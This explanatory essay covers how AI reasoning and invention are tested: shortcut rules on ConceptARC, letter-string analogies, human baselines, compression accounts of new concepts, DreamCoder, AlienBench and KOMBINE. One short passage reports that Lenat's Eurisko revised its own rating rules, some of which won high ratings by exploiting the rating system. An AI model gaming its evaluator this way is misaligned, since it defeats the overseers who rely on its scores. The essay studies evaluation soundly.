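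Hints in the prompt would remain a problem even with stronger models. Hla's prompts included the thought experiment about a person in an elevator, one of the ideas that led Einstein to general relativity. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) recommends giving a model only observations from before relativity and consistency requirements. But someone still has to choose the observations. Physicists in 1911 had many unexplained results, and anyone who writes a prompt that puts Mercury's orbit next to falling bodies has already made one of the important choices.

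Modern knowledge can also enter during the later stages of training. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers while training it to follow instructions, then trained it on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shaped its behavior in ways that don't fit 1930. A judge model trained on modern physics could similarly reward an answer for sounding like Einstein.

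The people who build and question a model already know general relativity, even if the model does not, so the test cannot fully meet Chollet's demand that a task be new to both. Researchers could reduce the influence of this knowledge by setting the prompts and the scoring before they see any answers, and by using the same prompts for many problems, including some with no famous solution. A test set in a world with invented laws can come closer, as long as the people who write the laws have no part in building or prompting the model.

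## Checking whether a correct answer rests on the intended concept

Even when a task is new to everyone, a solver can get the right answer from the wrong rule. Suppose a grid puzzle shows rows of three colored cells, and the output is always the cell in the middle. ARC programs usually receive each color as a digit, so the puzzle might look like this:

- blue, red, green (1, 2, 3) → red (2)
- yellow, magenta, cyan (4, 6, 8) → magenta (6)
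- red, green, orange (2, 3, 7) → ?

The answer is green. A solver that ignores position and picks the middle number by size also answers green, because 3 lies between 2 and 7. The two methods give different answers only in a row such as green, blue, red (3, 1, 2), where the middle cell is blue but the middle number is 2, which stands for red.

Models sometimes reach a correct answer through a rule other than the intended one. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, describe a puzzle about picking the middle color. Claude Sonnet 4 got the correct answer by taking the numbers that appeared least often, sorting them and returning the second smallest.

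### Many variations on one concept

Testing the same concept in many different forms can expose a shortcut, because a shortcut that works in one puzzle is unlikely to work in all of them. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) chose 16 concepts, such as sameness, counting, order, and inside and outside. They wrote ten puzzles for each concept, with three test inputs per puzzle, for a total of 480 test inputs. In one sameness puzzle, the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape. In another, it keeps the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, it copies both halves of a grid if they match, but only the left half if they don't.

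The puzzles are meant to be easy for people. In 2023 people averaged 91% across the 16 groups, with three guesses at each test input, and scored at least 83% in every group. The winner of the 2020 ARC contest averaged 51%, the runner-up 28% and GPT-4 19%. The winning program's group scores ranged from 23% on copying to 77% on extending lines to a boundary. People saw pictures while GPT-4 read digits, so some argued that a fair comparison required a model that accepts images. Mitchell (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, tested such a version of GPT-4 and concluded that neither it nor the text-only version had humanlike abstraction.

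Variations of a puzzle help only if the shortcut gives a wrong answer on some of them. In a puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude Sonnet 4 had to find the shape at the bottom. It chose the color that filled the smallest share of its bounding rectangle, which often works because the shapes on top hide part of the one below. This rule fits the examples and gives the right answer for all three test inputs, but it would fail if a thin or hollow shape lay on top.

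### Asking for the rule in words

Beger and colleagues, including Mitchell, tested three reasoning models on ConceptARC and asked each for its rule as well as its output grid. They sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule uses the concept the designers had in mind, an unintended rule fits all the examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule does not fit the examples. They compared these with the rules people had written in the 2023 study.

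The table gives results for one attempt. The models used a medium reasoning setting and could run Python code. The last column covers the models' answers to text input and people's answers to pictures.

| Solver | Correct, text input | Correct, image input | Correct answers with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | about 27% |
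| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | about 19% |
| People | – | 73% | about 7% |

When o3 read the grids as text, it was slightly more accurate than people, but more than a quarter of its correct answers came with a rule that did not capture the puzzle's intended concept. The same share for people is less certain, because the researchers could not classify 19% of people's rules for correct answers. Leaving those rules out raises the share to about 9%, still a third of o3's.

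With images, by contrast, accuracy understates how often the models grasped the concept. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the test inputs but produced the right grid for only 29.2%, and Gemini stated it for 23.5% but got only 5.8% right. The models often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. Python let them use image-processing software. Without it, o3's accuracy fell from 77.1% on text to 5.6% on images.

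A model may not have used the rule it states. Beger and colleagues checked this by comparing each stated rule with the model's output grid. When the puzzles were given as text, the two agreed in 92% to 98% of cases. The check is weakest for correct answers, because the intended and unintended rules then produce the same grid. Wrong answers are more informative. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini instead sorted the objects by size, used the color numbers to break ties and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong grid. Slightly over half of o3's wrong answers to text puzzles came with an unintended rule that fitted the examples, which is good evidence that it relied on such rules.

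The rules also vary from run to run. When the researchers gave each model 48 test inputs three times, its three rules for an input fell into the same class only about 55% of the time. The percentages therefore describe a tendency, and one odd rule is weak evidence of what a model can do.

### Changing the surface

A tester can also change features that should not matter. If a model has learned a rule about colored objects, its answers should not depend on which symbols stand for the colors. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits that stood for colors with signs such as "!" and "?" and gave the public ARC puzzles to GPT-5.2 at its medium setting. Averaged over two runs, its score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

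They take this as a sign that the model had overfitted to the digits. That may be right, since the digit version of ARC is widely available online, but unusual strings of punctuation may also be harder for a model to process. Replacing the digits with other digits, using different substitutions for each puzzle, would help separate the two explanations. The model still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so familiarity with the digits cannot explain most of its score there.

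A similar test uses riddles whose wording suggests a trick when there isn't one. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 was right 98.8% of the time when a riddle needed an inventive answer, but only 30.1% when there was no trick. GPT-5.4 fell from 91.1% to 43.5%. Both models often looked for a trick that wasn't there. The researchers scored the reasoning separately. On the riddles with a trick, Opus's reasoning justified the answer only 89.3% of the time, so nearly one answer in ten was right without a sound reason.

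### Letter strings in altered alphabets

The longest argument over surface changes is about letter-string analogies, which Hofstadter invented to study how people make analogies. If abcd changes to abce, what should ijkl change to? Most people say ijkm. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better than college students on most types of these problems and concluded that the ability to reason by analogy had emerged in GPT-3.

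Critics suspected that the model was relying on the alphabet's usual order in ordinary text. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, used a scrambled alphabet and wider gaps between letters. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, moved between two and 20 letters of the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. One of their alphabets swaps b and u, so b follows t. In an abcd-style problem where the last letter is replaced by its successor, qrst should then become qrsb, but a solver that uses the usual alphabet answers qrsu.

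On the simplest problems, people's accuracy hardly changed when the alphabet did, but the GPT models' accuracy fell sharply. Across all the alphabets, people averaged 75%, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. Both people and models did badly on harder problems, which also required steps such as reversing the order or skipping distracting letters. With three such steps, people scored 26% and GPT-4 20%, so the contrast between people and models holds mainly for easy problems.

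Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the obstacle was counting. To see that one letter comes two places after another in a scrambled alphabet, a solver has to find both positions. GPT-4 could identify such gaps only 10.8% of the time. It solved 21.7% of the analogies by itself. When it could write and run code, it solved about as many as people did. It used the code only to look up the positions of letters, without being told to. When the researchers told the same system not to run code, it did no better than plain GPT-4.

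This is a good answer to the claim that GPT-4 could not find the relation at all. The code turned a strange alphabet into familiar numbers, but Webb and colleagues point out that people also solve new problems by restating them in familiar terms. Difficulty with counting does not explain Lewis and Mitchell's other results, though. When they moved the missing entry in grids of digits from the bottom right corner to a random place, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose from 72% to 77%. The change required no extra counting, and GPT-4 correctly identified where the gap was in all nine test cases.

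Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, gave easier letter-string analogies to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models from 2024. Children scored 62% with the ordinary alphabet and 67% with a list of symbols. GPT-4o's score fell from 85% to 48%, and Llama 3.1's from 79% to 27%. Claude 3.5 could name the symbols before and after a given one about as well as it could letters, yet its analogy score fell from 68% to 46%. This is evidence that trouble counting along the list does not fully explain the drop. But the researchers limited each model's answer to ten tokens, which left no room to work through the problem first, while the children could take their time.

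All these models are old. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test of six recent models. They were right 80.3% of the time without reasoning and 99.3% of the time with a lot of it. On one item, reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 0 correct answers out of 100 to all 100. If counting was the main obstacle, models that reason before they answer have largely overcome it. Models that solve over 90% of ARC-AGI-2 would probably solve problems with altered alphabets easily, but the drops on symbol grids and riddles with no trick are reasons to test this.

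### Comparing errors

Wrong answers can show whether a solver has part of the concept. Many of the errors people made on ConceptARC were near misses. In one puzzle, for example, a person copied an object to the right place but deleted the original. The contest programs' errors were harder to interpret, and the winning program did not seem to be copying anything in the same puzzle.

Some errors come from reading the problem differently. Webb, Holyoak and Lu's 2024 preprint gives an example in which xklyw becomes xylkw in a scrambled alphabet. The intended rule is to sort the letters, but swapping the second and fourth letters also works. Applied to hrqaj, sorting gives jrqah and swapping gives haqrj. In the published version, 38% of the errors GPT-4 made with code followed a valid alternative rule, compared with 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's earlier data. *Structural Ranking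 of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) notes that this was the most common kind of error people made in those data.

Neither similar rates nor closeness to the right answer shows that models and people think alike. Stevenson and colleagues asked what mmnn becomes if cd becomes bd. The expected answer is llnn. Three children answered mm, while six runs of GPT-4o answered lmmn, which has two of the four letters right. Children's wrong answers were generally further from the expected ones than the models' were, although the children coped better with new alphabets. The researchers learned more from the kind of error. Given that ab becomes acc, all four models sometimes turned gh into gcc, copying the letters instead of the relation, which neither the adults nor the children did.

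### What a human baseline can establish

People have at least three scores on ConceptARC, all from the same study. They averaged 73% on the first guess and 91% with three guesses, and at least one person found the intended rule for 476 of the 480 test inputs, or 99%. On text, o3 scored 77%, which beats only the first-guess average. The first-guess average is the right comparison for a model with one attempt, but the 99% is better evidence that the puzzles are fair, because it means almost every puzzle has a rule people can find.

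Whether GPT-3 had reached human level also depended partly on which people it was compared with. Lewis and Mitchell's online participants did better on the simplest letter strings than the students in the 2023 study. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that the procedure or the pool of participants may explain the difference. They also restricted their sample to native English speakers with a perfect approval record on the recruitment site, and the children in Stevenson and colleagues' study all came from one Montessori school.

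Pay affects how hard people try. ConceptARC's participants earned about $12 to $15 an hour, and pretending to fail a puzzle was always quicker than solving it. Lewis and Mitchell paid a flat $7 for the letter-string problems, but added $1 for each correct answer on a test with short stories. Moskvichev and colleagues removed 67 of ConceptARC's 482 participants, either for failing very easy puzzles or for giving empty or nonsensical explanations. Some of those who remained still gave up and submitted a blank grid. Removing careless participants makes sense when measuring what people can do, but the resulting average no longer describes everyone who took the test. The ARC-AGI-3 baseline is even more selective because it is the median of only the players who completed a level.

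A human baseline can show that ordinary people can do a task, and how a model compares with a particular group under particular conditions. A claim about typical human ability requires the median score of a broad, motivated sample. The best performer's score is the better standard for whether a task is possible at all. None of these figures shows that people and models solved the task in the same way.

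### Human-like rules and merely correct ones

Beger and colleagues argue that models need human abstractions to generalize as people do and to explain themselves to people. They do not call unintended rules wrong, and they accept that nonhuman methods can be valuable in science, for instance in finding patterns in proteins.

A system should not be penalized for reaching a general rule in an unhuman way. Looking up letters by position works in any alphabet, and a person who did it with pencil and paper would get full credit. Most of the shortcuts on ConceptARC are not general. The rule about color numbers fails when someone recolors the grid, and the rule about density fails when a hollow shape lies on top. Other cases fall in between. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini removed a magenta cell if it touched empty space connected to the edge of the grid. A path to the edge is a sound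 test of being outside, but this rule would leave the center of a solid 3-by-3 magenta block in place because that cell touches no empty space.

A better check is whether the solver's rule still works when the tester changes something the concept does not depend on. Even so, a test with few examples still relies partly on human preferences. If ab becomes ac, then gh could become gi or gc, because the example fits both. Scoring gc as an error measures whether the solver shares people's sense of which rule is natural, rather than its ability to learn a rule. Sharing that sense is still useful in a system that has to follow people's instructions.

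### Whether the scores predict performance elsewhere

A test of new learning would be most useful if its scores predicted how well a system handles other unfamiliar problems. These studies offer little evidence on this, and most of it is discouraging. The two contest programs scored 21% and 19% on the hidden ARC tasks, but 51% and 28% on ConceptARC, which uses the same format with simpler puzzles. The 2-point gap on ARC did not predict the 23-point gap on ConceptARC. Moskvichev and colleagues suggest that the original tasks were too hard to reveal the difference, which is plausible because both programs failed about four out of five of them.

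Scores on familiar versions also poorly predicted how the models ranked on the other versions. Llama 3.1 beat Claude 3.5 by 11 points on ordinary letter strings but lost by 19 on symbols. Claude Opus 4.6 did better than GPT-5.4 on riddles with a trick but worse on those without one.

These comparisons cover a few systems, all tested on puzzles. They show only that a score may not carry over even to a close variant of the same test, not whether a model that does well on ARC-AGI-3 will learn a new job or unfamiliar software faster than other models. To find out, researchers could record several models' scores on a novel-task test when the models are released, then measure how quickly each learns real tasks that no benchmark covers. They would also have to check whether the novel-task score improves on predictions made from release dates and general benchmark scores alone.

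## Formal accounts of inventing a concept

A tester who teaches a system the ◇ rule already knows the rule, so they can mark each answer right or wrong. The correct answer to EF ◇ GHJ is JHGEF, for example, and the share of new cases the learner gets right shows how well it has learned. A tester who asks a system to invent a useful operation on strings has no correct answer to compare with. If the system proposes "write the first string twice and leave out every third letter", the tester has to decide whether the operation is new and whether it is useful. Having a particular operation in mind would not help, because the system would then be guessing the tester's concept instead of inventing its own.

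### Why novelty is not enough

In the forum discussion about angular momentum, a reader also asked about a language model that solves a mathematical problem by introducing a new definition people find useful. The post's author replied that a short script could already produce definitions in bulk by filling in the template "a topological space in which any subset with property P also has property Q". (A topological space is a set in which some subsets count as "open", which lets mathematicians describe nearness without measuring distances.) With 100 properties, the script would print 9,900 definitions. The author guessed that some would be new and useful, but wouldn't be very impressed by them, and would be more impressed by a model that was the first to come up with one of the standard notions of curvature.

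Mathematicians use some definitions of this form. In a T1 space, for example, every finite subset is closed, meaning that everything outside it is open. Swapping the two properties gives a space where every closed subset is finite. But the whole space is always closed, so this definition just means that the space is finite. The script prints both definitions and has no test for which one is useful.

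### Boden's kinds of creativity

In *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010), Margaret Boden, a philosopher who studied creativity and AI, defines creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable. An idea is P-creative (P for "psychological") if it is new to the person who has it, even if it has been in textbooks for years. It is H-creative (H for "historical") if nobody is known to have had it before. The proposal to see whether an AI system can derive general relativity from the physics of 1911 would test P-creativity, since Einstein has already derived the theory.

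Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, consider H-creativity nearly impossible to confirm, except on a few problems with checkable answers, such as open conjectures in mathematics. They study P-creativity instead, which they say can be confirmed with only a record of the model's earlier behavior. That record is not quite enough, because a model may have read an idea in training without ever writing it. They also think the difference between P-creativity and H-creativity is shrinking for language models, since a model that has absorbed most human writing will find few ideas that are new to it but already known to others.

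Boden also describes three ways of being creative. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. Exploratory creativity finds something new within an established style or set of rules, such as a chess opening nobody has tried. Transformational creativity changes the rules, which allows ideas that were previously unthinkable.

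The definition-printing script is combinational. Boden agrees that a computer can produce new combinations forever, but doubts that many would be interesting. She thinks transformation is also fairly easy. Some art programs of the time made random changes to their own rules, and the resulting images could look unrelated to the ones they came from. It was hard to define a good image clearly enough for the program to choose the best ones, so a person chose them.

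Alan Bundy, in a comment on the essay, questions the distinction between exploration and transformation. When rugby's governing body changes a rule, it transforms the game, but it also explores a larger space of possible rules for ones that make the game safer or more attractive to watch. A program that changes its own rules usually explores a larger space too, and Bundy says the programmer who defined that space has already done the hard part. On this view, whether an idea is transformational depends on which space the observer has in mind.

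### When a new primitive is worth its cost

In another approach, the compression account, inventing a concept means adding a primitive, a basic named unit, to the language in which someone writes solutions. The primitive is worth keeping if it shortens the solutions by more, in total, than the length of its own definition.

Suppose a primitive costs 20 units to define and shortens each solution from 15 units to 10:

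| Number of tasks | Total without the primitive | Total with the primitive |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 45 | 20 + 30 = 50 |
| 4 | 60 | 20 + 40 = 60 |
| 10 | 150 | 20 + 100 = 120 |

The primitive takes up more space than it saves over three tasks, breaks even at four and saves 30 units over ten. Most of the script's definitions are worthless for the same reason, since each is short but few would shorten enough proofs to make up for the space they add.

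In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) trace the idea back to the way we write numbers. If the only symbol is a stroke for one, writing 999 takes 999 strokes. Adding symbols for ten and a hundred reduces this to 27 symbols, nine of each kind. The new symbols have short definitions because each stands for ten copies of the one before.

They find a similar pattern in mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, where entries build on earlier ones in up to about 300 layers. Entries in the highest layers are typically not much longer than those in the lowest. But if every term were replaced with its definition until only basic terms remained, an entry's length would roughly double with each layer, and the longest would grow to about 10^104 terms. That figure counts a repeated piece every time it occurs, so it measures the repetition that definitions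 save rather than the entry's distinct content.

The same arithmetic applies to intermediate claims within a proof. A mathematician can prove a claim once, name it and refer to it later, or repeat its proof wherever it is needed. Suppose the claim's proof has size |p| and the main proof uses it u times. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, keeps the name when

(u − 1) · |p| > u + 1

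The left side is the size of the copies that naming the claim removes, and the right side is the size added by naming the claim and referring to it. A claim with a proof of size 10 is worth naming if the main proof uses it twice, since 10 is more than 3. If the main proof uses it only once, naming it removes nothing and adds 2.

People evidently name things for reasons other than compression. In mathlib, 74% of named claims within proofs are used only once, so the names organize the proof without shortening it.

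In a sample of OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics, the proofs achieved 31% of the compression possible from reusing repeated pieces, compared with 73% in mathlib. Among proofs that use no automated tools, the figures were 55% and 86%. Mathlib's contributors review and shorten proofs before accepting them, so editing probably explains part of the gap. The figures also concern claims rather than concepts, but a prover that often repeats a piece it could have named is missing the simplest opportunities to create a primitive.

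### How DreamCoder builds a library

DreamCoder, the program-writing system that researchers later adapted to ARC, creates new primitives automatically. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, start it with a small programming language and a set of tasks, each with a few examples. It then repeats three phases:

1. In the wake phase, it searches for programs that solve the tasks, using a neural network to decide which to try first. It keeps up to five programs for each task.
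2. In the abstraction phase, it rewrites these programs in equivalent ways and looks for pieces they share. It adds a piece to its library if this reduces the combined length of the library and the rewritten programs.
3. In the dreaming phase, it generates random programs from the enlarged library, turns them into practice problems, and trains the network on these and on the tasks it has already solved.

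In one example, the wake phase finds a program that doubles every number in a list and another that subtracts one from every number. Both handle the first number, then do the same to the rest of the list until nothing is left. This shared part may be hard to see in the original code, and the two programs have about 10^14 possible rewritings between them. DreamCoder stores these compactly enough to search them in minutes. It finds the shared part, which programmers call "map" and which applies some operation to every item in a list. Adding map to the library shortens both programs, as well as later programs that change every item.

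New primitives can also build on earlier ones. From list tasks, DreamCoder first learned to filter a list, then used filtering to find the largest number, and used that to find the nth largest. It could then sort a list by taking the largest number, the second largest and so on. The sorting program has five function calls, and DreamCoder found it in less than ten minutes. The same program has 32 calls when written in the starting language, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would need more than 10^72 years to find it.

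A larger library can also slow the search, because the system has more functions to consider at every step. In a language with ten functions, there are a million possible sequences of six calls. If one new function shortens the solution to three calls, there are only 11^3, or 1,331, sequences to search. But if the system adds ten functions that don't help with the task, there are 20^6, or 64 million. The dreaming phase reduces this slowdown by training the network to ignore unlikely functions.

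Ellis and colleagues also tested versions of the system that saved whole solutions as new primitives without looking for shared parts. The full system solved more unseen tasks than these versions, so the benefit does not come just from storing more. On text-editing problems, the full system's score rose from 3.7% before learning to 79.6% afterwards.

One test of DreamCoder used 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from exam study sheets. Starting with arithmetic and general operations on lists, DreamCoder learned 93% of them. It also built up parts of vector algebra and a general inverse-square pattern, which it used for both Newton's law of gravitation and Coulomb's law of electric force. However, each task came with numbers that obeyed one equation, so DreamCoder did not have to discover which quantities belonged together, as physicists originally had.

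### Conditions for a useful primitive

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, turn the compression account into a definition. They consider a family of tasks, a language and a limit on how much searching a system can do. L(f) is the length of the shortest solution to task f that the system can find within the limit, and L′(f) is the same length after a new primitive joins the language. If the system finds no solution, the length is infinite. They call a primitive "generative" if it meets two conditions:

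- Amortized compression: cost of the primitive + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f), where the sums cover all tasks in the family.
- Feasibility extension: the system could not solve some of the tasks within the limit before, but can solve them with the primitive.

DreamCoder's learned library makes sorting possible, not just easier, because sorting in the starting language would take so much search that the system would never find a solution. The feasibility condition captures this difference, which the table of costs leaves out.

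As written, though, the two conditions do not work well together. Feasibility extension requires at least one task to have had infinite length before the primitive was added, so the right side of the compression condition is infinite. Any primitive of finite length then passes if the system can solve every task afterwards, even if the primitive is a million units long and makes every other solution longer. If a single task remains unsolvable, both sides are infinite and even an excellent primitive fails. The compression condition can therefore compare a primitive's length with the length it saves only for tasks that the system could already solve.

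One repair is to apply the compression condition only to those tasks and the feasibility condition to the rest, but this would reject a concept that made new problems solvable without shortening any old solutions. A better repair might be to give an unsolved task a large but finite description length, such as the length of a plain list of its answers. If the list took 60 units and the new solution took 10, a primitive 20 units long would be worth adding for that task alone, since the total would fall from 60 to 30.

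### The vocabulary gap and the verifier gap

Cao and Yang use "vocabulary gap" for the difficulty of inventing new primitives and keeping them for later use. They imagine a model that has never learned any mathematics and is shown five apples, seven chairs and three people, and they ask whether it could form the concept of number by itself and then apply it to other collections. They say no current system does this. They report no experiment, and one would be harder to run than the angular momentum experiment because words for quantities appear in almost every kind of text.

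They describe DreamCoder as a limited version of what they want. It invents and reuses primitives, but only in formal languages, and people supply the tasks and the standard of success. Language models have a different limitation. A model may invent a helpful abstraction while working on a prompt, as GPT-6 Astra did with the shorthand in its game notes, but the abstraction is lost afterwards unless something stores it.

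The "verifier gap" is the difficulty of judging whether a new primitive is worth keeping. Sometimes the standard is clear but the result takes a long time, as with a drug that needs years of trials. A harder case is a concept whose main uses nobody can describe yet. Someone who only counts sheep gains nothing from negative numbers, and to them an equation such as x + 5 = 3 seems to have no answer. Negative numbers give the equation an answer, and they also let people ask what the square root of −1 is, which they could not have asked before. An evaluator with a fixed list of counting problems would have rejected them.

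The same thing can happen with the figures in the table. An evaluator who knows of three tasks should reject the primitive, because 50 is more than 45. If seven more such tasks turn up later, that decision will have been a mistake. The compression account gives a definite answer only after someone has chosen the tasks, and a concept may be valuable mainly for tasks that nobody listed.

Developers of mathematical libraries deal with part of this problem by trying out definitions. *Structuring Definitions in Mathematical Libraries* (Gusakov and Nelson, 2025) describes how contributors use a candidate definition to write computer-checkable versions of standard theorems, and drop it if it proves unwieldy. This works well for an established subject, where people already know which theorems matter, but a concept that starts a new subject has no standard theorems to try it on.

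An automatic score could substitute for evidence of a concept's later use, but it may reward the wrong thing. Aksenov and colleagues suggest that compression could help AI systems find interesting mathematics. One of their measures divides the length of a theorem's proof by the length of its statement, so a short statement with a long proof scores highly. They note that logicians can easily produce dull theorems with enormous scores, for instance by stating that a formal system contains no proof of 0 = 1 shorter than some gigantic number of symbols. They would also give credit to results on which other valuable results depend, much as Google's PageRank rated web pages by the links to them. That helps with concepts already in use, but no results depend on a new concept yet.

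Early programs had both kinds of trouble. Cao and Yang describe Douglas Lenat's Automated Mathematician, a 1970s program that looked for interesting concepts by changing small programs in the language Lisp. It seemed very inventive, but Lenat later concluded that much of its success came from the language, in which random changes often produced meaningful mathematics. His next program, Eurisko, could revise its own rules for judging what was worth pursuing, and some of those rules gained high ratings by exploiting the rating system. Cao and Yang want future systems to revise their standards as they invent concepts, but acknowledge that such systems could drift away from their original goals.

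### Whether invention is more than recombination

Cao and Yang contrast invention, which changes the space a system searches, with recombination, which searches within it. DreamCoder makes that contrast look less sharp because, as Ellis and colleagues point out, programs written with its learned library have equivalents in the starting language. Each defined term can be replaced with its definition until only old terms remain. Even negative numbers can be translated this way, since mathematicians can define −2 as a pair of counting numbers, such as (3, 5), that stands for 3 − 5. If every new concept is a long combination of old ones, invention and recombination may differ only in how much computation they take.

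Proofs can become far longer without intermediate lemmas. Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that, in standard systems of logic, any proof that uses lemmas has a counterpart without them. Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov later showed that, in the worst case, the counterpart's length grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, such as 2 to the power of 2 to the power of the original length. Aryal also describes an example by the philosopher George Boolos in which a proof that fits on a few pages with lemmas would be too long to write down in the physical universe without them. Ordinary mathematics is far from this worst case, but some mathlib proofs would still become at least 2^300 times longer without lemmas.

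*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) argues that even AI agents a billion times faster than people will have to stay in areas of mathematics that definitions can compress, because a billionfold speedup only reduces a number like 10^104 to 10^95. New concepts also cannot make every problem manageable. Aksenov and colleagues give the example of proving that no choice of true and false values satisfies a long logical formula. For typical formulas, most experts believe that no set of definitions would make the proof short.

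The existence of a long version also doesn't mean that anyone could have found it by trying combinations of basic operations. Ellis and colleagues produced the 32-call version of DreamCoder's sorting program by expanding the five-call version.

Some additions to a language let it express things it could not express before. General-purpose programming languages can already describe any computation, so a new function only makes their programs shorter. But a language that can only join strings, with no loops or other operations, cannot reverse a string of arbitrary length, however long the program, so adding reversal would give it a new ability. In science, a new concept may also depend on a new instrument. For example, before thermometers, nobody could have produced a table of temperatures by rewriting existing records.

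However, for a system with a general-purpose language and a fixed body of data, the difference between invention and recombination seems to be one of computing time and memory. That difference may still determine what the system can do, as DreamCoder's sorting program shows. Boden's previously unthinkable idea is then one that a thinker could not have reached with the resources available. Invention is therefore a matter of degree and depends on those resources. For example, the same new concept might let a laptop solve a problem it could not solve before, but save a supercomputer only an hour.

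## Tests of invention

A test of invention has no answer key, so its designers need something else to compare an idea with. They need a record of what already exists to score the idea's novelty, and a use for the idea to score its worth. Because of the verifier gap, a new concept may not have an obvious use. Existing tests handle these problems in very different ways, and the results depend heavily on which methods the designers choose.

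### Departures from the familiar

In 1994 the psychologist Thomas Ward asked people to imagine animals from another planet. Most of the creatures had legs, two matching sides and other features of animals on Earth, and those imagined by professional science-fiction writers were much like those imagined by college students. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) turned the exercise into a test for language models.

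AlienBench measures the novelty of a creature on ten features, such as its symmetry, senses, movement and reproduction. Three language models act as judges and give a point for each feature that differs in kind from what is usual on Earth. A creature with six legs gets no point for movement because it still walks, but one that rolls or uses jet propulsion gets a point. A feature that the description leaves out gets no point. Each model being tested answers six prompts, 30 times each. One prompt just asks for a creature, one asks for a creature as different as possible from any on Earth, and the others set conditions such as high gravity or oceans of ammonia.

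The table shows average scores out of ten for six of the ten models. The last column is the overall score divided by the length of the answers.

| Model | Plain prompt | Asked to be different | All six prompts | Points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 6.88 | 8.74 | 6.55 | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 | 4.56 | 9.31 | 5.42 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.26 | 9.82 | 5.14 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.18 | 9.87 | 4.97 | 0.09 |
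| GPT-6 Astra | 3.07 | 9.61 | 4.36 | 0.43 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.16 | 8.82 | 3.28 | 0.30 |

All ten models scored at least 8.68 when the prompt asked for something different, so a low score on the plain prompt does not mean that a model can't depart from the familiar. The model may simply have taken "imagine a creature" as a request for something plausible. Ministral, a small open model, led on the plain prompt but came second to last when asked to be different. Rewording the plain prompt typically changed a model's score by 1.21 points, more than the overall gap between Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra.

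Longer descriptions also score higher, because they mention more features. Ministral's answers were about twice as long as Grok's. The effect of length partly explains why 100 people averaged only 1.93 on the plain prompt, below every model. They earned about £6 an hour and had little reason to write at length, so the result is weak evidence that people are less imaginative than the models.

AlienBench does not measure worth. A short script could score ten every time by choosing an unusual option for each feature from a list, much as another script could print mathematical definitions in bulk. A model may also be remembering its strange creatures from science fiction, and the score would not reveal this. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen acknowledge this and warn against treating the score as a measure of general creative ability.

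### Carrying a concept across an analogy

A test called KOMBINE also checks whether an idea makes sense. Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, give a model random pairs of unrelated things and ask it to connect them. In the simplest of the three tasks, the model links the pair through a chain of true facts. In the other two, it also has to invent something. The current version covers 35 models, including GPT-6 Astra.

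One of these uses an analogy. Given a blue whale and a mattress, Claude Fable 5 worked as follows:

1. It found matching facts. The whale's skin hosts barnacles, which feed on plankton, and the mattress's cover hosts dust mites, which feed on flakes of skin.
2. It found something on the mattress side with no counterpart on the whale side, a vacuum cleaner, which removes the mites and cleans the cover.
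3. It carried these relations across and invented a "whale groomer drone", which removes the barnacles and cleans the skin.

In the other task, called blending, the model writes an abstract description that fits both things and then invents something that combines them. For Adam Smith and bacteria, Claude Opus 4.5 described independent agents whose local signals create order without central control. It then invented a "market colony" that divides labor and spreads its practices by contagion.

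A language model first judges whether the connection is valid, and an invalid connection scores zero on every measure. Software then measures surprise by how far apart the connected things are in meaning, and originality by how far an answer is from the most similar answers other models gave. In the two invention tasks, judges also check whether the new concept is coherent or feasible, and how well it uses the connection.

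The models found a valid chain of facts 59.0% of the time, a valid analogy 53.4% of the time and a valid blend 43.4% of the time. With blends, they mostly had trouble producing a valid abstract description. When they had one, they described a coherent new concept 97.1% of the time. Schapiro and colleagues suggest that analogies are easier because an analogy describes one thing using structure the other already has, while a blend needs a new description that compresses both. If so, the models are weakest at the step most like forming a new primitive.

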